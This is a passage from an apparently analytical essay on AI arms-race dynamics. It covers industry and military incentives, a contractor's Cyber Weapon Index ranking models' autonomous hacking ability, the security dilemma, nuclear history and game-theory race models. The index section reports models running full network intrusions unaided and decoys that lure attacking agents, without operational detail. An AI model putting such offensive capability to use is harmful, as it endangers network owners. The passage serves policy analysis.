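His other warning, which gets less attention, was that federal money might come to dominate scholars because research had become so expensive, and that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy.

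That fits AI better than the warning about the arms industry does. Arms manufacturers in 1961 relied on government orders, whereas frontier developers get most of their money from investors and commercial customers. The Pentagon therefore has less influence over them, but it depends on them for knowledge. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, argue that progress on international security will depend on better information from AI laboratories, just as the theory of nuclear deterrence depended on nuclear scientists. But many of those scientists worked in government-funded laboratories, while AI experts often work for companies with products to sell. Pruet and colleagues report that none of the experts they interviewed felt able to predict how AI would change security. This openness makes them more credible, but officials still have to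 rely on companies they may need to regulate.

### What each group gains, and what it could lose

Defence contractors gain when a threat seems greater, because military budgets usually grow. In August 2025 the US Army combined dozens of contracts involving Palantir, the data company that supplies the Maven targeting system, into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Two months earlier Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, raised $2.5 billion from investors at a valuation of $30.5 billion. That valuation depends on large future orders, which governments might not place if they felt less threatened.

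Military contractors don't necessarily gain from a race between AI developers. A company that builds military software on someone else's model wants that model to be reliable, cheap and available for years. A dangerous failure can end a programme, and testing or defensive work can be as profitable as work on weapons.

Rivalry helps frontier developers argue for lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from their 2025 submissions to the US government. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state-level rules could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. In December 2024, Sam Altman told Fox Business, in a joint interview with Anduril's chief executive, that America's adversaries would use the technology.

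Developers have also spent more on politics. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

But developers don't all want the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, and Altman agreed. Such calls could be self-serving, since a leading company may gain from limits that preserve its lead. They are harder to dismiss when restraint hurts the company, as it did when OpenAI paused training and lost ground. Racing also harms developers,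 through accidents and the expense of replacing a model every few months.

Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, according to figures Abiri cites. They need rapid growth to earn that money back, and a government that sees AI as a national contest is more likely to help with power, land and permits. OpenAI estimates that a single five-gigawatt data centre of the kind it pitched to the White House could cost $100 billion.

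A race can also cost investors money. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Anyone who had paid for a lead saw competitors offer the same performance for far less. Investors who own shares in banks and utilities could also lose money if AI makes those companies easier to hack.

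Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, profits from an AI race because every competitor needs chips, but it loses sales when a government tries to win by denying chips to a rival. In May 2025 it expected new American export restrictions to cut its sales by $8 billion in one quarter. Nvidia therefore has good reason to promote investment in AI while opposing the export controls that officials justify by rivalry with China.

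Rivalry gives politicians a clear opponent and a simple promise to make. In 2025, when the Republican senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that America should out-innovate China and not burden its developers with European-style rules. Democrats have also promised to keep America ahead, though they more often argue that sensible safeguards help it stay there. In China, President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips.

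It is hard to tell how many votes talk of an AI race wins. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban argued that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Voters also worry about children, jobs and electricity bills, and state politicians don't like losing the power to make laws.

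### A contractor measures the threat

Governments can't see every foreign hacking tool, so they rely partly on others to estimate the danger. Whoever makes the estimate chooses what to test, which results to call alarming and what to recommend. Someone selling a product can make each of these choices in a way that helps sales, without publishing a false number.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 18 American and Chinese models by how well they hack. Booz Allen is a consulting firm and a major US government contractor. Its testers gave each model control of an attacking computer, with no special tools, and ran two kinds of test. One measured how far the model could get through an intrusion, from scouting a network to taking full control of it, with and without a stolen password. The other measured whether it could find flaws in compiled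 software without the source code. The testers judged the intrusions from network traffic and security logs, so a model couldn't earn points by claiming success.

The index averages the two scores. Anthropic's Mythos scored 86 for intrusion and 74 for finding flaws, which gave it an index of 80. Grok-4.5 came second with 49. Mythos took control of the network in every attempt when it had a stolen password. It was also the only model to succeed from outside without one.

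Booz Allen concluded that the United States must "aggressively develop" AI agents for authorized attacks, as well as AI defences. It also asked for binding deadlines for energy, water and other essential companies to prove they can withstand AI attacks. These measures would create demand for what it sells. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* notes that the company introduced a product, Vellox Labs Guile, alongside the report. Guile lures attacking agents towards decoys. Booz Allen recommends this kind of deception, which it says cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests.

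Booz Allen had already mixed research with marketing that year. In its video for an earlier report, *AI Cyberattacks Are Accelerating*, the company says that "the AI adversary is here" and asks viewers whether they are ready. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* covered that report as news, though it identified the company as a federal contractor.

The findings may be correct even if the people reporting them stand to gain, so the sensible response is to test them.

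Other sources support Booz Allen's central claim that at least one model can complete an intrusion alone. OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks* reports consistent results from several benchmarks. Senator Warner's account of what Mythos did to classified American systems also supports the claim, though it is second-hand.

Other claims are less well supported. Booz Allen reported "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, but in its own table the nine American models average 38 points and the nine Chinese models 19. It also predicted that within six months most models would be able to complete an intrusion alone, but didn't show how it reached that figure. Both claims make the threat from foreign attackers look closer than the published scores do.

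The forecast could still come true. In the index's update of 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) put three of 30 models at this level. The best Chinese score for carrying out an attack had risen from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86. Booz Allen republished its original report unchanged and put the new rankings in an addendum, which makes its predictions easier to check. However, outsiders have no agreed standard for checking them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) starts from the premise that reliable cybersecurity metrics are currently lacking.

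The call for more offensive agents is the least well supported. If models can break into ordinary company networks, those companies need better defences. The index doesn't measure whether a new American attack tool would deter anyone.

### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is more concerned with how people use the idea of an AI arms race than with whether there is one. He describes a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops safety rules to win the race, then regulates later from a position of strength. This makes sense only if the lead will last, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

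Abiri argues that leads in AI are brief, citing Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Ideas spread through published research, open models and people who change jobs. But models that are close in chat can be further apart in hacking. In Booz Allen's first ranking, the best American model scored more than twice as high as the best Chinese one. That gap narrowed within two months, which supports Abiri's view.

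Abiri's case that good rules cause little delay is weaker, because most of his evidence comes from other industries. After reforms that included fixed timetables, the US drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut approval time by 40%. These examples show that regulation can be faster when it is run better, but they don't compare it with having no regulation. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI rules, but their answers were about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

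The evidence about AI itself is mixed. Abiri notes that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This undermines the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but it also shows that rules can cause delay, as OpenAI's own safeguards for Astra did. A delay of that size matters to the race only if it would change who wins or what the winner could do.

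Abiri argues that a country racing to develop AI gives its adversaries the same dangerous tools a few months later, with fewer safeguards. He is probably right about capabilities that spread easily and mainly threaten civilians. But a short lead can have lasting uses. An agency that uses six months of superior hacking to hide inside a foreign network may keep that access after its rival catches up. Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, so the case for racing depends partly on what intelligence agencies can do with a year.

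Abiri shows convincingly that companies and politicians use rivalry to oppose regulation, but it is harder to show that this changes policy. In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, citing American leadership, which fits the argument. But the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 the same administration began to review powerful new models before release. Abiri also doubts that private interest explains everything. He writes that some officials sincerely want security and that people tend to see contests as more zero-sum than they are.

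### When commerce loosens the controls

Commercial interests can also weaken policies meant to keep America ahead. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticize the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. A 2023 executive order, for example, set a threshold for powerful models at 10²⁶ calculations. Officials like such limits because they can count chips and inspect data centres. But Gupta and Reddie argue that the government never defined precisely what "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so the debate shifted away from threats and towards sales.

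Their main example is the US Commerce Department's January 2025 rules on exports of chips and models. Within four months the new administration announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December it let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, which gave the government its own financial interest in the sales.

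The sequence fits their theory but doesn't prove it. A new president might have changed the rules anyway, and a government might sell chips in the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. A better definition might not have stopped the sales either, since officials can decide that a clearly defined risk is worth the money. Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition is also very broad. It covers any AI system that someone uses, or could immediately use, to cause harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. That could include software for military logistics, so governments would still have to bargain over what to restrict.

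Their technical argument is strong for drones. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 chip, so a limit on the computing power used for training would never apply to those models.

It is less convincing for hacking. In Booz Allen's hardest test, which used a real, previously unknown flaw, only Anthropic's most advanced models found the flaw and only Mythos could exploit it. But Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, rivalled Mythos in an intrusion when Booz Allen's testers connected Sonnet to suitable tools and memory. Training power therefore matters for finding new flaws, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with a model that has tools and memory.

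Gupta and Reddie would replace fixed limits with continuous tests of dangerous tasks and use the results to update export controls. They recognize that companies could shape these tests in their own favour, and want evaluators to be independent of the firms whose systems they assess. Booz Allen might meet that condition because it doesn't build frontier models, but it can still profit from an alarming result. A government relying on such tests would also need evaluators independent of the companies that sell the defences.

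## How one state's military interest speeds up another's

An alarming estimate of a rival's hacking tools can sell defensive products, and it can also prompt a government to build better tools itself. If Washington does this, officials in Beijing have to guess what the new tools are for, and they may build more in turn. Theorists have explained how this can happen even when both governments want only to be left alone. The history of nuclear weapons includes examples of this, but also at least one rival that would probably have armed anyway.

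### The security dilemma, step by step

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Even a government that believes its neighbour is peaceful today arms as a precaution, because the neighbour's leaders cannot bind their successors. Most arms that protect one country can also hurt another. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever Britain intended. The neighbour therefore arms too, and both countries may end up poorer and no safer.

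Leaders make this worse when they don't understand how other states see them. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. He said any country that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that reasons like this assumes its rivals know it has peaceful intentions, so it takes their alarm as evidence that they plan aggression.

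Jervis compares four outcomes for a state: both sides hold back, both arm, it alone arms, or it alone holds back. Fear of being the only one to hold back drives the dilemma most strongly. Unless a country could survive that mistake, it has to respond to the first ambiguous sign rather than wait for clear evidence. Jervis also argues that if pressure from a military-industrial complex leads a government to value arms for their own sake, even two countries content with what they have will find it especially hard to cooperate.

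Officials may also stop considering restraint. A 1903 British army memo on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan described what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would.

Restraint is still dangerous against a country that wants to expand. In the 1930s, British leaders believed that Hitler had limited grievances that a fairer settlement could satisfy. Jervis uses this example to warn that people who understand the security dilemma can mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour.

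### When the dilemma is severe

The strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. To judge this, Jervis asks how much a country must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike first. The second is whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Forts can stop an army but cannot invade anyone, so a country that relies on them can protect itself without frightening its neighbours much. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

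| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, arms races are likely, and a crisis tempts each side to strike first | The dilemma remains, but each side can be fairly safe with forces similar to the other's |
| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of an attack, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

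A mistaken belief about a technology can lead states into an unnecessary race. Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that attack had the advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so they behaved as the top left corner of this table predicts. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if those leaders had understood their weapons, they would have been in the situation described in the bottom right corner, where even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure.

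### Why rivals cannot read a general-purpose model

General-purpose AI models do badly on the second variable because outsiders can't easily tell whether they are being used for defence or attack. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show whether the computers inside are repairing software or searching a foreign power grid for flaws. Even a full copy of the model wouldn't reveal its purpose, since the same model can do both, depending on the instructions and tools its users give it. For example, the NSA has used Mythos on both American and Chinese networks. A Chinese official who knew only that the agency had the model could not tell whether it was mainly for defence or attack, and would be reckless to assume defence.

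Some uses of AI are easier to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis quotes a British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, who said that practical people could recognise the clear cases on either side even though there was no fine line between offensive and defensive weapons. Publishing a fix for a widely used router is clearly defensive, because it protects a rival's networks too. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme is clearly a plan for attack. Jervis also observes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret software flaw is useful to an attacker only while it stays secret, so states hide the AI tools whose purpose is most obvious.

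It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict. On biosecurity, it cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

In hacking, the answer also depends on timing. Attackers need only one way in, but a single patch can protect every computer that installs it. An intruder has a reason to act early, because a routine update may close the flaw or remove the hidden access. A country whose missiles could be destroyed on the ground faces similar pressure, but a cyberattack on a power grid would rarely remove the victim's ability to hit back. Hacking probably belongs near the top left corner of the table, although the reward for striking first is smaller than it was for the generals of 1914.

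### Secrecy and the missile gap

When a government can't see what a rival has, it tends to plan for what the rival could have. Officials expect more blame for underestimating a threat, which might lose a war, than for overestimating it, which wastes money. The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is the standard example of how large an overestimate can become.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in service during 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The estimate was of what Soviet factories were able to produce, but politicians and journalists often treated it as a forecast of actual production. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged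 them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so when analysts found no launch sites, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the planes had missed them. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, generally gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential election.

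By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The usual figure today is four. The United States had several dozen, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

The American build-up continued despite better information. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. Some of this made sense, because the new missiles were harder to destroy on the ground and so reduced the temptation to strike first. But the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. Soviet secrecy had hidden a weakness for a while, but it also helped to produce this much stronger opponent. In October 1961 the United States publicly announced its superiority, which exposed Khrushchev's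 bluff. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for real inferiority.

AI may be harder to estimate than missiles were. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted the way planes can, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They fear that two governments could look at the same systems and both conclude that they would win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its networks. Public estimates of how far behind China is already disagree, and satellite photographs can't resolve the disagreement.

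### The hydrogen bomb decision

During the missile gap, a government reacted to weapons that didn't exist. The decision to build the hydrogen bomb raises a harder problem, because the rival really was working on one.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building the "Super", a bomb that would fuse light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired this committee of leading scientists and engineers.

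In October all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the Super. Six thought that the United States should never make one, and hoped that its example would help to limit war. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied their advice to a proposal that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They argued that a foreign test would probably be detectable without inspectors, and that American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if a country broke the pledge.

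Scientists and politicians did much to create the military demand for the fusion bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build one since the war. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, feared that the Soviet Union would get there first. Military commanders were slower to make the case. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the advisory committee that the weapon's main value would be psychological, though by January the chiefs were arguing that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only country to have it.

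President Harry Truman met his three main advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that this left no choice. He did not ask how much it would matter if they built it first. Jervis treats that question as the real disagreement. Advocates of a crash programme argued that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Opponents thought America's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead.

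Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became a dissident, left the best-known evidence on whether Soviet scientists would have matched American restraint. He had joined a group working on the bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's government already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have stopped it from pursuing the weapon. He thought Soviet leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick, or for a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have tried to exploit it.

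Sakharov had no reason to flatter the Soviet government, and the date its work began supports his account. His testimony is strong evidence against the hope that America's example alone would have been enough. It is weaker evidence against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, since he was a young physicist in 1950 and took no part in Stalin's decisions. A pledge would also have let the United States find out whether the Soviets would hold back, because a test would have exposed a violation.

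Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely even if the Soviet Union had pressed on. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 also used fusion, but its design was more limited and it had about 4% of the explosive power. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb that worked on a comparable principle until November 1955. In York's view, America's large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. If he is right, a country can sometimes hold back safely even when its rival won't, so Sakharov's testimony doesn't settle whether Truman chose well.

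This matters for AI because people who reject any pause often ask only whether China would pause too. They also need to show that falling behind for a time would be disastrous. People who expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage think it would be, as the advocates of the Super did. This is less obvious for hacking tools, since a defender can use the delay to repair networks. However, Fermi and Rabi could rely on distant instruments to detect a test, and nobody has an equally simple way to detect the training of a dangerous model.

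### What China's military buys

Published contracts are good evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found 343 AI contracts from part of 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the money went on intelligence analysis, maintenance, information warfare and autonomous vehicles. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were still leading suppliers, but many contracts went to universities and to younger companies that reported no state ownership.

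The two counts come from different searches, so they don't measure how fast spending grew. They also leave out secret contracts, which may be the ones that matter most for hacking. Many of the published contracts are for narrow software of the kind the Pentagon also buys, and they don't show that the PLA is pressing Chinese developers to build more capable general-purpose models.

Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse, and would find it much harder to defy the armed forces in public the way Anthropic did. China has a national policy of "military-civil fusion", which means using civilian technology for military ends and the reverse, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American planner may therefore reasonably treat any strong Chinese model as available to the PLA. But that is a judgement about what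 the PLA could obtain, and the estimates of 1958 show how easily such judgements turn into claims about what a rival already has.

In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They added that the PLA probably plans to use large language models to spread false information and support attacks on networks. The agencies have sources that outsiders lack, but they don't publish the evidence, and some of them want the same capabilities.

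Chinese planners can draw similar conclusions about the United States from public information. The press has reported the US military's interest in hacking Chinese networks. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials in each country may regard their own side's moves, including the PLA's contracts, as a response to the other's.

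### Is China racing towards general AI?

The PLA could buy AI eagerly even if China's leaders weren't trying to be the first to reach AGI or superintelligence, a term for far more capable systems. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that AI might one day let a leading country keep its lead indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already acting on that idea.

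Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not visibly racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They also compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information and an interest in tougher policies exaggerated foreign threats. China's 2025 "AI Plus" policy supports their reading because it focuses on using AI across industry and public services.

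Some evidence suggests that China may be racing. Since 2017 official Chinese plans have aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly want superintelligence, and cite its chief executive's statement that AGI is now the company's primary objective. The Chinese government may not share this goal, but it could adopt it quickly. A secret programme would also leave little public trace, so the lack of visible racing is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than it would be in a more open country.

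On balance, the evidence supports the view that there is a military competition in AI and that China wants to lead the industry, but it does not establish that the Chinese state is rushing towards superintelligence. This fits the academic consensus that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes. Scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. The review also discusses Barnhart's work on the space race, in which the superpowers also competed for prestige. If prestige is an important motive in AI, better defences and reassurances will slow the competition less than the security dilemma suggests.

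The American government hasn't consistently behaved like a racer either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on chips, including the H200. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that help build it.

Even a false claim about a rival can change what that rival does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. This is a security dilemma, but unlike the usual kind, it can begin with a speech about winning, before either side has built anything new.

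### Smaller wars as testing grounds

Governments also learn what to fear from other countries' wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars speed up military AI among the great powers. These include wars between a great power and a weaker country, such as their main example, the war in Ukraine. Their argument has two steps, which they describe as "not equally secure".

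There is better evidence that such wars help states develop and spread AI weapons. Both sides in Ukraine have tested AI-assisted targeting and drones that can navigate through electronic jamming. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognize a target in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video, and a Ukrainian official said in 2024 that it was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The war has cut development cycles from years to months.

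Lessons then spread from one country to others. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Iranian-designed drones. Lessons from using these drones in Ukraine help improve systems that Iran later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kempkey and colleagues consider it almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development of AI weapons in this way.

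They are much less sure that the result is an arms race that makes war between great powers more likely. Armed forces elsewhere did invest in autonomous weapons and defences against drones after seeing them work in Ukraine. If leaders come to believe large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons decide wars, each state will want to produce more than its rivals. If leaders also believe these weapons favour the attacker, they will have a reason to strike first. Faster systems would also leave them less time to think in a crisis. Past arms races were most dangerous between established rivals, as the United States and China are.

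Kempkey and colleagues also set out serious objections. Cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks in Ukraine ruinously expensive, which suggests that the technology may favour defence and make war less attractive. They cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that spending on military AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that defines an arms race. Countries may also be modernizing at the same time for their own reasons, rather than in reaction to one another. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that competition in military AI is likely to intensify, while any resulting rise in the risk of great-power war is plausible but uncertain and possibly modest.

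Cameron Stanley's call for the Pentagon to learn from Ukraine's cheap drones is direct evidence of an American reaction, because he cited a foreign war as a reason to change what the Pentagon buys. His account of Maven's role in the Iran campaign gives Chinese planners a similar reason to want faster targeting. A Chinese budget or order that cited that campaign would be much better evidence of a reaction than a general rise in spending. Even that evidence would mostly concern drones and targeting software, so smaller wars are less clearly linked to the race between frontier developers than to the race in drones.

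## What models of technology races show about safety

A foreign war or a rival's new weapon can give a government reasons to hurry, but we can't tell from those reasons how much danger the hurry adds. Because nobody can rerun the history of AI with fewer or friendlier rivals, game theorists study the question with models. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, then work out what it would choose if it acted only in its own interest. The results are no better than the assumptions, but anyone can change an assumption and see how the risk changes.

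### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

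The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to carelessness. If μ is 10, teams' skills usually differ by much more than the one point a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.1, carelessness matters far more than skill.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

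Military interest can be read as raising e, the enmity between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss armed forces as customers. A developer may recover after losing customers to a rival, but a government that expects a hostile army to use the winning system has more to lose. Military funding could also affect other parts of the model, for example by adding teams.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

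Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and a working AI is worth e more if the team owns it. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The team also takes on extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

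s = μ/(ne), or s = 1 if μ/(ne) is greater than 1.

With two teams and μ = 0.8, enmity of 0.4 gives s = 1 and no risk of disaster. Enmity of 0.8 gives s = 0.5 and a 50% risk, and enmity of 1 gives a 60% risk. Adding teams also raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, enmity of 0.4 gives a 60% risk.

For example, suppose the two teams with enmity of 0.8 both start at complete safety. Each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.6. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, it wins 62% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.63. The other team has the same incentive, and neither has a reason to stop until both are at 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but the large added risk has reduced its expected payoff to 0.3.

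Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but suppose an inspector could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.7. At enmity of 0.8 or 1, both teams would prefer a lower level, so both choose 0.7. The risk of disaster can't exceed 30%, however much the teams dislike each other. At enmity of 0.8, the rule also raises each team's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.42, so both teams should want it, although each would still gain by secretly breaking it.

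Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be. A government might value its own success at 100, a rival's at 20 and a disaster at 0. Compared with winning, losing to the rival would leave it 80 points worse off and a disaster would leave it 100 points worse off, so e is 0.8. If the government revalues a disaster at −100, the second gap grows to 200 points and e falls to 0.4. In the two-team example, the risk disappears if both teams make this change. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes teams more careful, and can offset the carelessness caused by fear of a rival.

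In this simplified model, teams choose their safety level only once, are equally hostile to one another, and can't learn from small accidents. People outside the race who might be harmed have no say. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, but in practice some also improve the product. For example, an army would want to prevent a hacking agent from disabling the army's own network. Most importantly, Armstrong and colleagues assume that speed costs safety, so their results can't be evidence for it. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts.

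### What competitors know about each other

In the two-team example, an enmity of 0.4 is harmless only because neither team knows how capable it is. The table shows the same teams' risk of disaster when they know more, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 0.8.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
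| 0.4 | 0% | 62% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 73% |

A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When both teams know everything, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, because it can take only as many precautions as will keep the other team from trying to overtake it. At enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.25. When skill matters much more, the risk falls in all three cases, but more slowly when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability.

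Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes precautions. The risk of disaster usually rises as the race becomes more decisive.

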